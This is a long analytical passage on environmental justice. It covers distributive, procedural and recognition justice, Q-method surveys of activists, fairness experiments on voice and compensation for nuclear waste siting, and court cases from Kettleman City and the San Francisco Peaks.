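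Edwards and colleagues argue that capabilities are fundamentally about well-being, so theorists of environmental justice should say more clearly what well-being is. Sen prefers to speak of freedom, because people also value things that don't make their own lives go better. If a family living on a river fishes partly out of duty to its ancestors, a list of capabilities based on well-being might leave out one of the family's main reasons for staying there.

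### One standard for all three

Capabilities can seem to unite the three dimensions under one standard. Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes the social bases of self-respect and protection from humiliation, which covers much of recognition. Her capability for control over one's environment includes political participation, which covers much of procedure. A theorist can then say that distribution, procedure and recognition matter for the same reason, because people need all three to live lives they have reason to value. This is more satisfying than three unrelated principles, and it applies to risks that participatory parity handles badly.

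However, capabilities cannot be a separate fourth dimension if they already include the other three. *The multiple meanings of justice in the context of the transition*, Silveira's working paper on the low-carbon economy, lists capabilities as one of four dimensions but also describes them as encompassing the other three. An auditor using that list could count the family's exclusion from a meeting twice, as an unfair procedure and as a lack of political capability.

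Putting participation and self-respect on a list also does not explain them. Nussbaum's ten capabilities are separate, and she does not let people trade one for another below the threshold. The conflicts between money and respect that Fraser described therefore reappear as conflicts between items on the list. The list still improves on treating respect as a good to share out, because it specifies what people need respect for. But it does not provide a single principle that would refute the ambitious claim that there are three separate wrongs.

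Sen himself thinks that capabilities alone are not enough to judge whether an arrangement is just. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he points out that women tend to live longer than men when both get the same medical care. A government that cared only about equal capability to live a long life could give men better treatment than women for the same illnesses. Even if this worked, it would be unfair to women because of how the government treated them. The same reasoning applies to the river example. Suppose the agency knew about the mercury for ten years and did not test the fish because its staff thought that only backward people depended on them for food. Even if by luck nobody had fallen ill, and a complete clean-up let the family eat the fish safely again, the family could still object to the agency's reason for not testing them.

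## What activists mean by environmental justice

The family on the river and its complaints are invented, but Schlosberg started from what real campaigners ask for. In his 2004 article, he argues that most theories of environmental justice are incomplete because they deal only with distribution, and of limited practical use because they are not tied to what the movements demand.

### From demands to a theory of justice

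The argument is roughly that campaigners call fair distribution, fair procedure and recognition justice, so a theory limited to distribution leaves out part of what justice is. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can sincerely demand what nobody owes them. For example, a mediocre painter may expect others to treat him as a genius.

Schlosberg is more careful, saying that the presence of three notions of justice in the movement demonstrates the plausibility of a plural theory, not its truth. A better use of the evidence is to test theories of justice. Theorists already test their principles against judgements about cases, such as Young's clerical workers and Fraser's banker, but those judgements mostly come from academics. People who live beside a plant have usually thought about it for longer. If they still object to a secret vote after the county has offered them money, a theorist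 who thinks only the money matters should explain why they are mistaken. Their judgement isn't decisive, though, because they have an interest in the result.

Schlosberg's choice of movements also limits his evidence. He picked a few issues that he considered the most potent of the moment rather than surveying the thousands of groups that work on environmental justice, and the campaigners he quotes are mostly critics of economic globalisation. His evidence would not have included a garment worker who wants trade negotiators to open rich countries' markets to her employer, though she also has a view about justice.

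### Trade, food and Indigenous land

Schlosberg's clearest example of a distributive demand comes from Global Trade Watch, an American campaign group that helped organise the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO). The group accused the WTO of concentrating wealth among a few people while making most of the world's people poorer. He finds the same complaint about how environmental harms and benefits are distributed. An economist could deny that the WTO had this effect and still agree that such an effect would be unjust.

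As an example of a demand for participation, he quotes Clement Rohee, then Guyana's foreign minister, who complained in Seattle that richer countries had hijacked the process and marginalised small economies. Rohee could have made this complaint even if the talks had been heading towards a good deal for Guyana. More than 1,120 organisations from 87 countries signed a statement that called the WTO's rules undemocratic and asked for a review with the full participation of civil society. Both are demands for participation, but Rohee wanted a larger role for his government and the organisations wanted one for people outside government, so a reform could easily satisfy one demand and not the other.

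The food campaigns give an example of recognition. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva points out that regions of India are known partly by their cooking oils, which depend on the local plants. When a ban on local production pushed people towards imported soybean oil, she saw it as an attack on their cultures. Cheap soybean oil and generous payments to the millers would not have resolved her objection.

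This is less clearly misrecognition. Officials might admire a region's cooking but ban its oil for an unrelated reason, and people would then lose part of their way of life without anyone having denied them equal standing. Schlosberg says that ways of life disappear because others devalue them, but campaign statements can't establish that cause. A better example is COICA, a federation of Indigenous organisations in the Amazon basin, which demands that governments and campaign groups recognise that people live in the region at all. Its complaint resembles Eastfield's about the map, except that some of the people overlooking the inhabitants are environmentalists.

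An environmentalist would be inclined to support most of these groups anyway. Schlosberg gives a harder test of the idea in a footnote. Environmental groups in the Pacific Northwest of the United States used to disparage logging communities but later came to recognise the loggers' concerns, and the two sides often designed plans for change that both could accept. He concludes that one can recognise a community without agreeing with its idea of a good life.

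### Sorting the 17 Principles

The 17 Principles of Environmental Justice, which activists wrote for themselves, provide a check on this reading. Delegates to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit adopted them in Washington, DC, in October 1991. The table sorts the principles by dimension, with each principle's number in brackets.

| Best fit | Principles |
| --- | --- |
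| Distributive justice | Protection from toxic waste and nuclear testing (4); safe work (8); compensation, reparations and health care for victims (9) |
| Procedural justice | Participation as equal partners at every level of decision-making (7) |
| Recognition justice | Public policy based on mutual respect and free of discrimination (2); education that values diverse cultures (16) |
| Several dimensions | Self-determination (5); Native peoples' treaties and sovereignty (11); rebuilding cities and rural areas with fair access to resources and respect for local cultures (12); informed consent and a halt to medical experiments on people of colour (13); opposition to military occupation and exploitation (15) |
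| None | The sacredness of Mother Earth (1); responsible use of land for humans and other living things (3); an end to the production of toxins (6); unjust government acts as violations of international law (10); opposition to multinational corporations' destructive operations (14); consuming less (17) |

Six principles fit one dimension, five fit several, and six fit none. Another reader would classify some of them differently. For example, the sixth could go under distributive justice if a fair distribution of poison means none for anyone, and so could the third if it concerns what later generations inherit. But the seventeenth, that individuals should change how they live, is hard to place under any dimension.

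The thirteenth principle shows why some principles belong under more than one heading. A doctor who experiments on people without their consent makes a decision that belonged to them. If she chooses people of colour because she thinks less of them, she also denies them equal standing. A single act can involve both wrongs, so a principle that covers both does not show that they are the same.

All three dimensions appear in this document, which is older than Schlosberg's account and Fraser's 1995 article, and that is good support for the checklist. But the document is also evidence that the checklist leaves out some of what activists want. An official could consider shares, procedure and standing without ever asking whether the toxins should exist, or what a corporation's business does to the places where it operates.

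### How Q method groups people

Statements such as the 17 Principles are compromises, which largely hide the differences between the people behind them. In *Critical Environmental Justice in Contemporary Scholarship and Movements*, Schlosberg, Rickards and colleagues (2024) asked activists and scholars from around the world for their views using Q method, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers look for people with similar rankings.

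According to *Understanding the Diverse Meanings and Practices of Environmental Justice* (Della Bosca and Moraes, 2021), the team collected the statements by searching Google and Google Scholar for "environmental justice" in each of the world's regions and choosing relevant works from the top 20 results. It took 639 statements by activists and 711 by academics from material published between 2018 and 2020. The team sorted these by theme and cut them down to three sets of about 30, on what environmental justice means, what obstructs it and what enables it. It drew its participants from the people found in the same search.

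Each participant places the statements on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with only a few spaces at the extremes. Here is a miniature version with three invented participants and five invented statements. Each participant must use every score from 2 (agree most) to −2 (agree least) once.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racism is a root cause of pollution | 2 | 1 | 0 |
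| The pursuit of profit is a root cause | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Residents must take part in decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Protests should disrupt business as usual | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| New laws can solve the problem | −2 | −2 | −2 |

We find the correlation between two people here by multiplying their scores for each statement, adding up the results and dividing by 10, which is the sum of any one person's squared scores. For Ana and Ben this gives (2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.9. The correlation is 0.2 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.1 for Ben and Cleo. Factor analysis makes similar comparisons among many participants at once and groups people with similar rankings. Ana and Ben would belong to one viewpoint and Cleo to another, even though all three put new laws last.

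The forced ranking makes people reveal their priorities, but it also makes low scores easy to misread. Ana may think new laws would help a great deal, but she had to rank one statement last, and she agreed with the other four even more.

The analysis groups people rather than wrongs, so finding four viewpoints wouldn't mean there are four kinds of injustice. It also wouldn't count against the three dimensions if everyone who held a given viewpoint cared about all of them.

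### Agreement about causes, disagreement about the state

Schlosberg and colleagues found strong agreement with critical environmental justice, which traces environmental injustice to race, gender, capital, colonisation and power. Its supporters want to move beyond remedies that rely on the liberal state. The University of Sydney's *Plurality in environmental justice* (2024) reports four distinct but overlapping discourses, or sets of ideas, within this agreement. Participants differed about whose knowledge counts, how people should participate, what governments and courts should do, how to put ideas into practice, and when to use disruptive tactics.

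So the participants agreed mainly about the causes of environmental injustice, and disagreed about participation, among other things. This is compatible with his earlier reading, since people who all want a say can disagree about whether a public hearing gives them one.

The University of Sydney describes the study as the first empirical evidence that the critical approach is widespread. That seems fair for people who publish on the subject. But the search would have missed a resident of Eastfield who had only ever written to the county board, as well as campaigners who fight polluters without calling it environmental justice. The team also found the participants through the same literature that supplied the statements they ranked, so their agreement with one of its main approaches is not very surprising. And Q method can show that a viewpoint exists, but not how common it is.

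Pearse, Schlosberg and colleagues (2025) later studied obstacles and strategies as part of the same project. In *Compounding barriers to environmental justice*, they found broad agreement that elite power creates injustice, particularly through political and corporate corruption. They describe four kinds of barrier: structural marginalisation, including past and present violence; weak legal and political institutions; policy processes that silence communities; and a mixture of bureaucratic cultures and the movement's own strategic dilemmas. Structural marginalisation underlies the other three.

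In March 2026 the project published its fourth and last paper, on strategy. Participants broadly agreed that movements should focus on racial and socioeconomic injustice, but they favoured three approaches, according to the University of Sydney's *New SEI-led research on strategies for realising environmental justice* (2026). The first seeks decolonial and redistributive change in solidarity with Indigenous peoples and other marginalised groups. The second relies on networks of people without official power to disrupt politics. The third uses practical methods to bring local knowledge, participation and recognition into public, political and legal forums. Participants most often disagreed with mainstream strategies that focus on traditional policy-making and legal institutions.

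This disagreement is hard to reconcile with the finding about barriers. If weak legal institutions obstruct justice, stronger ones should presumably help. An activist can want good courts and still have given up on the ones she has, but then she is disappointed in particular institutions and need not reject the law itself. The third approach works partly through legal forums, which also suggests that not all the participants had abandoned them.

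### The critical challenge to the three dimensions

The sociologist David Pellow had already turned this distrust into a criticism of the field. In *Toward a Critical Environmental Justice Studies* (2016), he argues that scholars and most activists seek laws, reforms and concessions from the state and capital, which leaves in place the powers that produced the injustice and may strengthen their legitimacy. He also wants researchers to study several forms of inequality together, including the treatment of other species, to follow harms from the human body up to the whole planet, and to confront the assumption that some populations are expendable. He applies all this to Black Lives Matter, the American movement against racist violence by police and others, because he thinks police violence and pollution in Black neighbourhoods have common roots.

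The charge against the three dimensions is that they direct attention to what an authority should do and leave capital, race and colonial rule in the background. Suppose the county satisfies all three in Eastfield by giving it a fair share of the smoke, a proper hearing and a new map. The company that runs the incinerator could still build its next one in a poorer county abroad, where nobody holds hearings.

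In *Decolonizing Environmental Justice Studies* (2020), Lina Álvarez and Brendan Coolsaet argue from a Latin American perspective that scholars who apply Western ideas of justice in formerly colonised places can reproduce colonial relations there. For instance, an agency that asks people living along a river what share of the water they consider fair has already assumed that the river is a resource to divide. Coulthard makes a similar objection to recognition by a state.

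A defender of the three dimensions can reply that recognition and procedure already cover much of this criticism. Institutional racism is a clear case of misrecognition, and treating people as expendable is an extreme one. Colonial rule is a procedural injustice because it takes decisions away from the people entitled to make them. Young's objection to the company that closes its plant in Ohio was about the power of capital. The dimensions do not have to rely on the state either, since Schlosberg places much of recognition outside it. In the case of the incinerator abroad, the auditor mistakenly stopped at the county line, and she can correct this by including people beyond it in her comparison.

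The reply describes wrongs well but explains them less well, because the term "misrecognition" doesn't account for why officials keep overlooking the same people, or who profits when they do. Schlosberg was aware of this problem and discusses the geographer David Harvey, who thinks that a movement with many local ideas of justice cannot defeat global capital without a single universal critique. Schlosberg agrees that activists must confront the processes that generate injustice, but thinks they can do so in the particular places where people experience them, without all adopting the same programme. The 1991 delegates apparently saw no need to choose, since they demanded equal participation and condemned multinational corporations and military occupation in the same document.

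The reply also does not address Pellow's strategic worry. Many activists have worked with the state without trusting it. Chowkwanyun (2023), in *Environmental Justice: Where It Has Been, and Where It Might Be Going*, calls their approach "inside-outside" because they build their own alliances and still deal with formal institutions. A good example is Shepard, who reviewed *Power, Justice, and the Environment*, a book Pellow co-edited (Shepard, 2006). She co-founded a community group in West Harlem and chaired the US Environmental Protection Agency's advisory council on environmental justice.

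If Eastfield's residents take seats on the siting committee and lose the vote, the board can say that they took part, but if they refuse the seats, the board will probably vote without them. Pellow has identified a real drawback of taking the seats, but a survey of activists' opinions can't show which choice leaves people with less smoke. That would require evidence about what happened to communities that made each choice.

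## Experiments and surveys on fair treatment

Residents who lose a committee vote on where to build a plant may still feel less wronged if they had seats on the committee than if nobody had asked them. They may hope to win the next vote, or they may value having a say for its own sake. Campaigners' statements rarely help to choose between these explanations, because people excluded from the decision usually end up with the plant as well. An experiment can give everyone the same outcome and vary only whether they have a say.

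### Voice before and after a decision

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared trial procedures. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), they distinguished decision control, the power to determine the verdict, from process control, the power to determine what the judge hears. The parties have process control in an adversarial trial, whereas in an inquisitorial trial the judge both investigates and decides. Participants in simulated disputes tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer, even when they lost, and were willing to let somebody else decide as long as they could present their own case.

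A defendant may prefer to present her own evidence because she expects a better verdict, and Thibaut and Walker explained the preference largely in this way. The preference alone therefore doesn't show that people value a procedure for its own sake. To test Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation, an experimenter must let people voice their views when doing so cannot improve the result.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they can give their opinion. They gave 179 undergraduates a work task with a goal to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who never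 spoke did. The students' sense of control over the goal explained part of the effect of speaking on these ratings, but not all of it.

The students who spoke after the goal was set had little reason to hope for an easier one, so on the instrumental explanation they should have found the procedure no fairer than the students without a voice did. They found it fairer, which suggests that people value being heard apart from what it gets them. The students who spoke beforehand found it fairer still. That further difference is roughly what the prospect of influence adds, and it shows that people care about influence too.

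Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports two studies in which people appraised their own written work after experimenters had randomly promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Those who appreciated having a voice tended to see the evaluation as more just. But the experimenters randomized only the promised influence, so this link may arise because people who already think a process is fair are more pleased to take part in it.

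It is also unclear which dimension the 1990 experiment tested. The students who spoke afterwards were heard but could not affect the result, so they got only part of a fair procedure. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler had suggested that people see an opportunity to speak as a sign that their group regards them as full members. If that is why the students gave higher ratings, the experiment is evidence about standing at least as much as about procedure. A work goal in a laboratory also matters much less than a risk of death, so the effect may not be the same size in Eastfield.

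### Paying people to accept nuclear waste

If people cared only about what they receive, offering them money should make them more willing to accept a burden, or at least no less willing. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) tested this in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. They started from Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists had generally assumed that payment adds to altruism, so a higher price would bring in more blood.

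Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents when money was offered, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206. The amount of money made no difference.

These large drops are hard to explain if residents treated the money as just another benefit, but we can't tell from them what the residents cared about instead. A resident who had been willing to accept the site out of duty may have stopped seeing it as a duty once she was offered money for accepting it. She may also have inferred from the offer that the site was more dangerous than she had thought, in which case she was still thinking about her share of the risk.

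Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) suggest instead that people may play "hard to get" to raise the reward. They expect this mainly when a motivated person has enough market power, as a town on one of the few suitable rock formations does. The refusals would then be a bargaining tactic and weak evidence about fairness. But larger offers did no better, which counts somewhat against this explanation, since we would expect at least a few people to stop holding out as the offers rose.

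The explanation closest to recognition is that residents see the money as a bribe and resent officials who think their consent is for sale. *A fairway to fairness* (Bal, Stok and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on how people judge fairness in energy projects, reports that cash compensation can provoke this reaction. But it cites studies in which people saw the compensation as a bribe and still thought the benefits mattered more. Compensation in kind seems to work better overall than cash. One possible reason is that choosing a suitable benefit requires officials to find out what a community needs, which might address complaints about procedure and recognition as well as distribution.

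So the county could make things worse by paying Eastfield, even though the payment would improve Eastfield's share. This probably depends on who proposes the payment and when. Residents who ask for compensation after a proper hearing are unlikely to see it as a bribe.

### Weighing process against distribution

The Swiss compensation surveys did not compare procedures. Between December 2008 and May 2009, researchers in German-speaking Switzerland ran three studies that did. They described possible ways of choosing a nuclear waste repository, and each description combined three features:

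- The process ranged from no voice for the public to extensive involvement, with clear rules and independent experts.
- The distribution rule put the repository in the region that had benefited most from nuclear power, in a region where few people would be affected, or in a region that volunteered.
- The outcome covered whether the country built a repository at all and whether it built new nuclear plants.

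In the first two studies, each feature had three versions, giving 27 possible descriptions. Each participant ranked 11 of them from most to least preferred, and the researchers used conjoint analysis to estimate from the rankings how much each feature contributed. Suppose moving from the worst process to the best adds 4 points to a participant's score for a decision, while the same move adds 2 points for distribution and 4 for the outcome. Process then has a weight of 4 out of 10, or 40%. The actual weights were as follows.

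| Participants | Process | Distribution | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 volunteers from universities in Zurich | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 56 people outside academia | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| 83 student teachers | 45% | 27% | 28% |

Process outweighed distribution in every study. The outcome mattered most in the first two, but its descriptions there also mentioned renewable energy and imported electricity, and people may have had strong views about these. The researchers removed these details in the study of student teachers, and the weight of the outcome fell to 28%. They also gave the two remaining parts of the outcome only two versions each, and features with fewer versions tend to get lower weights in this kind of analysis. That may have exaggerated the importance of process relative to the outcome, though not relative to distribution, which still had three versions.

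The 34% weight measures how much difference procedure made among the options on offer, not how much people care about procedure in general. The worst process gave the public no voice, but none of the distribution rules was outrageous, and every region had to have suitable geology. If one rule had sent the waste to the poorest region because its people could not afford lawyers, distribution would presumably have counted for more.

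Among the rules for distribution, participants liked the one that the region benefiting most should host the repository, and disliked the ones about few people and about volunteers. Their dislike of the volunteer rule casts some doubt on the hope that consent will settle siting disputes, although none of the participants was being asked to volunteer.

Participants ranked the options by preference, which isn't quite the same as judging their fairness, so those outside academia also rated some descriptions for fairness on a six-point scale. A fair process with a just distribution averaged 4.06, and an unfair process with an unjust distribution averaged 1.77. This confirms that the researchers and participants had similar ideas of fairness, but both features changed at once, so their effects on the ratings cannot be separated.

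Based on research on repository siting, Krütli ranks clear rules, transparency and meaningful information ahead of voice and the power to decide. He considers a fair procedure necessary for acceptance but not sufficient.

Distribution mattered more in other studies of nuclear power. Bal and colleagues describe one in which both kinds of fairness predicted whether people would accept a decision to rebuild nuclear plants, but distribution had a much stronger effect. In another, researchers asked about distribution, procedure, and whether decision-makers treated the public's views with respect. All three predicted how satisfied people were with public hearings and whether they thought the hearings were legitimate, but only fair distribution significantly predicted whether they accepted more nuclear plants.

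The second study suggests that the disagreement is partly about what people are judging. Research on courts and politics had found something similar. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw reported in 1985 that distributive justice explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with outcomes as procedural justice did, while procedure has especially strong effects on what people think of authorities. A resident of Eastfield could sensibly approve of the hearing and trust the board but still not want the incinerator.

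People's priorities also depend on their stake in a project. In research on Australian wind farms, people who stood to gain or lose directly were influenced mainly by whether the outcome favoured them, while others in the community cared more about a fair process and equal outcomes. None of the Swiss samples consisted of people living near a proposed site, and the researchers expected the outcome to matter more to such people.

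### The missing experiments on recognition

Bal and colleagues found that most studies of how people perceive fairness in energy projects measure distribution or procedure, and that recognition entered this research only recently. They found no experiments with interacting decision-makers that explicitly addressed recognition. Yet Baasch (2023), in *Towards an integrative understanding of multiple energy justices*, describes recognition as the predominant theme of publications on energy justice. Despite this attention, researchers seldom test whether the public distinguishes recognition from the other dimensions.

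Some of the studies that the review counts under recognition could instead be counted under distributive or procedural justice. In one, people felt that low-income households should pay less for energy, which is a view about distribution. In another, people complained that disadvantaged groups had too little say in the siting of a spent nuclear fuel repository, which is a view about procedure. Both studies show concern for groups that officials overlook, but they don't show that people would still object to this if distribution and procedure were fair.

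Research on workplaces comes closer. Psychologists in this field distinguish formal procedures from personal treatment, which they divide into respect and adequate information. According to Bal and colleagues, statistical analyses support treating distribution, procedure, respect and information as independent. That is good evidence that people can distinguish disrespectful treatment from unfair procedures. But it gives four kinds of fairness instead of three, and respect in conversation is narrower than recognition, since officials might be polite to everyone they meet and still use Eastfield's planning map.

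Economic games raise the same difficulty. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Players often reject a split of 70 to 30 or worse, so they clearly want more than just money, but they might be objecting to the unequal split or to the contempt they see in the proposal.

Recent experiments have concentrated on the more familiar dimensions, distributive and procedural justice. Joon, Patt and Tröndle surveyed 2,230 people about four principles for distributing the effects of climate policy. *Energy justice and citizens' willingness to participate* describes a choice experiment with 768 people on both sides of the Mexico–United States border. Vulnerable groups and young people were more willing to lead local energy projects that prioritised households short of energy, or that brought civil organisations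 and several levels of government into the decisions.

An experiment in *Limiting support for environmental policies* is more useful for testing whether people judge distributive and procedural justice separately. Its 495 participants read about a policy with a fair or unfair distribution and a fair or unfair procedure, then rated how unfair each was. Participants rated the unfair procedure as less fair, but the difference in procedure explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings of the procedure, while the difference in distribution explained about 21%. The unfair procedure had no significant effect on ratings of the distribution.

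People who disliked the distribution also tended to condemn the procedure, even when the procedure was fair. The description of the unfair procedure may have been too mild, which would explain its small effect, but not why the distribution had such a large effect on ratings of the procedure. If a county surveys Eastfield and residents say the hearing was unfair, the county may therefore be learning mostly that they hate the incinerator.

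*Is It All about a Science-Informed Decision?* (Schwarz, 2022) quantitatively examines all three dimensions, and the relations among them, in Germany's search for a nuclear waste repository. To find out what each contributes on its own, an experimenter would have to vary all three independently. For Eastfield, the experimenter could write eight versions of the story, combining a fair or unfair share of pollution, a hearing before or after the vote, and a map that shows the town or leaves it out. If 800 people were assigned randomly and evenly to the versions, the experimenter could compare the 400 who saw the town on the map with the 400 who didn't. Pollution shares and the timing of the hearing would be the same on average in both groups.

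The map would be the difficult part. Readers might object to it only because they expect the town to get the next plant too. The experimenter could tell them the map has no effect on siting, but some may not believe her. Others may not care about a map they have just seen, though they would resent one that officials had used for twenty years. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that people don't care about recognition.

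### From people's judgments to justice

The experiments support the limited conclusion that people judge fairness by more than what they get, and that they can distinguish procedure from distribution, though imperfectly. This counts against the view that nobody would care about a secret vote on where to put an incinerator if the incinerator went to the right town. There is much less evidence that people distinguish recognition from both procedure and distribution.

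Evidence that people care about fair treatment doesn't refute a theorist who says they would be wrong to care. Nor does rating two complaints separately show that they are different kinds of wrong, since people can rate theft and fraud separately even though both are wrong for the same reason. Conversely, if people's anger about the smoke affects their view of the hearing, that doesn't show that the two complaints are one. Whether unfair procedure and lack of recognition are wrongs in their own right depends on arguments like those about the same site chosen in three ways. A survey on who should control AI wouldn't settle the question either.

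One way to resist this is to treat justice itself as a matter of perception. Baasch understands justice as a subjective belief, and holds that there are many perceptions of energy justice, sometimes contradictory, instead of a single energy justice. This approach helps researchers understand why a project meets resistance, since people resist what they believe to be unjust. As an account of what a county owes its residents, it has the unwelcome consequence that the county could turn an unfair decision into a just one by changing how people feel about it. The research on voice suggests an easy way to do so.

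### Token voice

Eastfield held its only public hearing after the vote, which closely resembles the experimental condition in which students gave their opinions after the experimenter had set the goal. If the result carries over, residents will think the process fairer than if there had been no hearing, even though the hearing could not have changed the incinerator's location. A board that knows this research might hold hearings because they are easier than changing its plans.

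Token voice is a chance to speak that has no influence on the decision. It is most worrying when officials disguise it. Residents who think the decision is still open may accept the result because they believe the board weighed their objections. Since that belief is false, their acceptance is very weak evidence that the board treated them fairly.

A late hearing is harder to assess when the board openly says that it has already voted but wants to hear what people think. Some residents may value such a hearing, and not necessarily because they are confused. Listening to someone can be a way of treating her as a person who matters, even if the listener cannot change her mind or she cannot change the listener's decision. But it would be a mistake to count residents' appreciation as consent to the incinerator.

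Token voice may also work less well outside the laboratory. A student leaves the experiment after an hour, but Eastfield's residents have years to find out that nobody read their submissions. Krütli warns that violations of procedural fairness might have a "long memory". Bal and colleagues report that people want to take part before officials have made the crucial decisions, want officials to take their opinions seriously, and value active participation more when they can influence major decisions. The psychologist Linda Skitka has argued that a fair procedure does little to change people's view of an outcome when they have strong moral convictions about it.

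But the board may not need the residents' goodwill to last for years. It needs them not to sue or block the road until the contractor has finished, and one well-run hearing might achieve that. To judge whether the hearing was more than a token, an auditor should therefore ask what the board could still have changed at the time, and whether it changed anything. She should also check separately how the benefits and harms are distributed, since residents can rate the hearing highly and still be exposed to the smoke.

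## Four legal disputes over land, language and culture

An auditor who decides that a hearing was a formality can write a critical report, but a judge can cancel the permit if a law fits the complaint. People who feel ignored or insulted may find that the closest law concerns air pollution or freedom of religion. In four disputes, from California, Arizona, Norway and Australia, it mattered a great deal how well the law fit the complaint.

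### An incinerator review in English

Kettleman City is a small, mostly Latino farming town in Kings County, California. Chemical Waste Management wanted to add an incinerator to the hazardous waste landfill it ran four miles from the town. The county did not translate its environmental review, although almost 40% of the town's residents spoke only Spanish. In January 1991, the county board upheld the permit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Unusual Allies Fight Waste Incinerator* (1991), the opponents included a farm worker, Marylou Mares, and a large grower, Joe Maya, who feared for his 2,700 acres of lettuce, tomatoes and melons.

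The Christian Science Monitor's *Fusing Civil, Environmental Rights* reports that the residents' suit accused the county of breaking environmental law and violating the civil rights of Spanish speakers. Luke Cole, one of their lawyers, also raised a complaint about distribution, saying that the company habitually put its waste facilities in poor, minority communities.

The California Environmental Quality Act requires officials to study a project's effects and inform the public before approving it. In *El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings* (1991), a judge of the California Superior Court, a trial court, found the county's report inadequate, mostly for reasons unrelated to language. For example, the company planned to offset its emissions by buying pollution rights from an oil refinery, and the county had concluded that the remaining effect was insignificant. The judge pointed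 out that the incinerator would still emit about half as much nitrogen oxide and fine dust as the refinery had. A study of the effects on farmland was also based on lead emissions of 0.221 pounds an hour, when the report's own figure was 0.44.

The county had also argued that the incinerator's emissions would equal only about 0.25% of the region's total. The judge rejected this argument because the dirtier the air already is, the smaller any new plant's percentage looks. By the county's reasoning, officials could approve 400 such incinerators one at a time, judging each insignificant, and double the region's pollution. Eastfield's complaint about its existing plants is fairly similar, but the judge considered the total pollution in the air basin, not who would breathe it.

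On language, he found that the lack of a translation had effectively kept residents from participating meaningfully in the review. He said that the law's emphasis on public involvement "would have justified" translating a long summary of the report, the meeting notices and the testimony at hearings. That is weaker than saying the law required translation, and the significant deficiency he found in the report was in its analysis, so the missing translation might not have been enough by itself to cancel the permit. In another case, the California Court of Appeal held that opponents had not shown that the absence of some Spanish translations was a prejudicial error, meaning one serious enough to overturn a decision.

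The residents also claimed that the board was biased because the county could tax the incinerator's revenue. The judge rejected this claim, since nobody had shown that a personal financial interest tempted the board's members.

The judge ordered the county to set aside the permit. The county could still have corrected and translated the report and then approved the same incinerator on the same site, but the residents eventually defeated the proposal. YubaNet (2016) reported a settlement in which state agencies promised the residents' group health programmes, air and water monitoring, and information in Spanish. The state regulator later published a Spanish version of its study of the town's vulnerability, *Evaluación de la Vulnerabilidad de Kettleman City utilizando Datos de CalEnviroScreen* (2024), as part of its work on the landfill's latest permit application. Residents can now read about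 the landfill in Spanish, but it remains about three miles from their town, which is more than 98% Hispanic or Latino, according to *Kettleman CRA* (2023), a memo to the regulator from the law firm Altshuler Berzon LLP.

### Treated sewage on a sacred mountain

The ski resort that Schlosberg and Carruthers discuss lies in Arizona on the San Francisco Peaks, which several tribes regard as a living being. It covers 777 acres of federal land, about 1% of the Peaks. After several years of unreliable snowfall, its owners asked the US Forest Service for permission to make snow from treated sewage. The water would contain one part human waste in a million, and it met the state's highest standard for recycled water, a grade that farmers may use on food crops.

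Procedurally, the review looks much better than the one in Kettleman City. Officials contacted the tribes more than 500 times, held between 40 and 50 meetings, and promised continued access to the mountain for ceremonies. In 2005 they still approved the artificial snow, which the tribes argued would spiritually contaminate the whole mountain. Some apparently objected to any artificial snow, even if it were made with cleaner water.

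Their main claim relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening anyone's religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, sided with the tribes in 2007. A panel of eleven then reheard the case and ruled against them in *Navajo Nation v. United States Forest Service* (2008).

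The majority took its definition of a substantial burden from two older Supreme Court cases. In one, South Carolina refused unemployment pay to a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays. In the other, Wisconsin prosecuted Amish parents for keeping their children out of high school. The majority concluded that a burden is substantial only if the government makes people choose between a public benefit and their religion, or threatens to punish them for following their religion. The snow did neither, and the trial judge had found that it would not physically affect any plant, spring, shrine or ceremony, so the majority said it affected only the tribes' "subjective spiritual experience".

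They also feared that any other ruling would give every believer a veto over public land. The surrounding national forest alone contains about a dozen mountains that tribes consider sacred. This worry is reasonable, but the law already lets the government justify even a substantial burden if it has a compelling interest. That safeguard would not have helped much here, because few people would call skiing a compelling interest.

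McNally (2015) argues in *From Substantial Burden on Religion to Diminished Spiritual Fulfillment* that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding of Native American religion. Hamilton (2008) takes nearly the opposite view in *The Ninth Circuit, Sitting En Banc, Attempts to Clarify the Definition of "Substantial Burden"*, arguing that applying the Act to federal land at all is a serious mistake.

The majority treated the complaint roughly as the identity model would, as one about damage to people's inner lives, and held that such damage does not count. On the status model, the tribes could have argued instead that the test is a uniform rule with unequal effects, like Fraser's election on a Jewish holiday. It protects a religion well if believers can practise it anywhere, as Adventists can keep the Sabbath, but badly if its sacred place is a mountain the government owns.

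The case is an imperfect example of disrespect without exposure, because the Navajo plaintiffs also argued that the Forest Service had not properly studied what would happen if people swallowed the snow. The majority refused to consider this argument because the plaintiffs' lawyers had left it out of their original complaint. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2009, and the approval stood.

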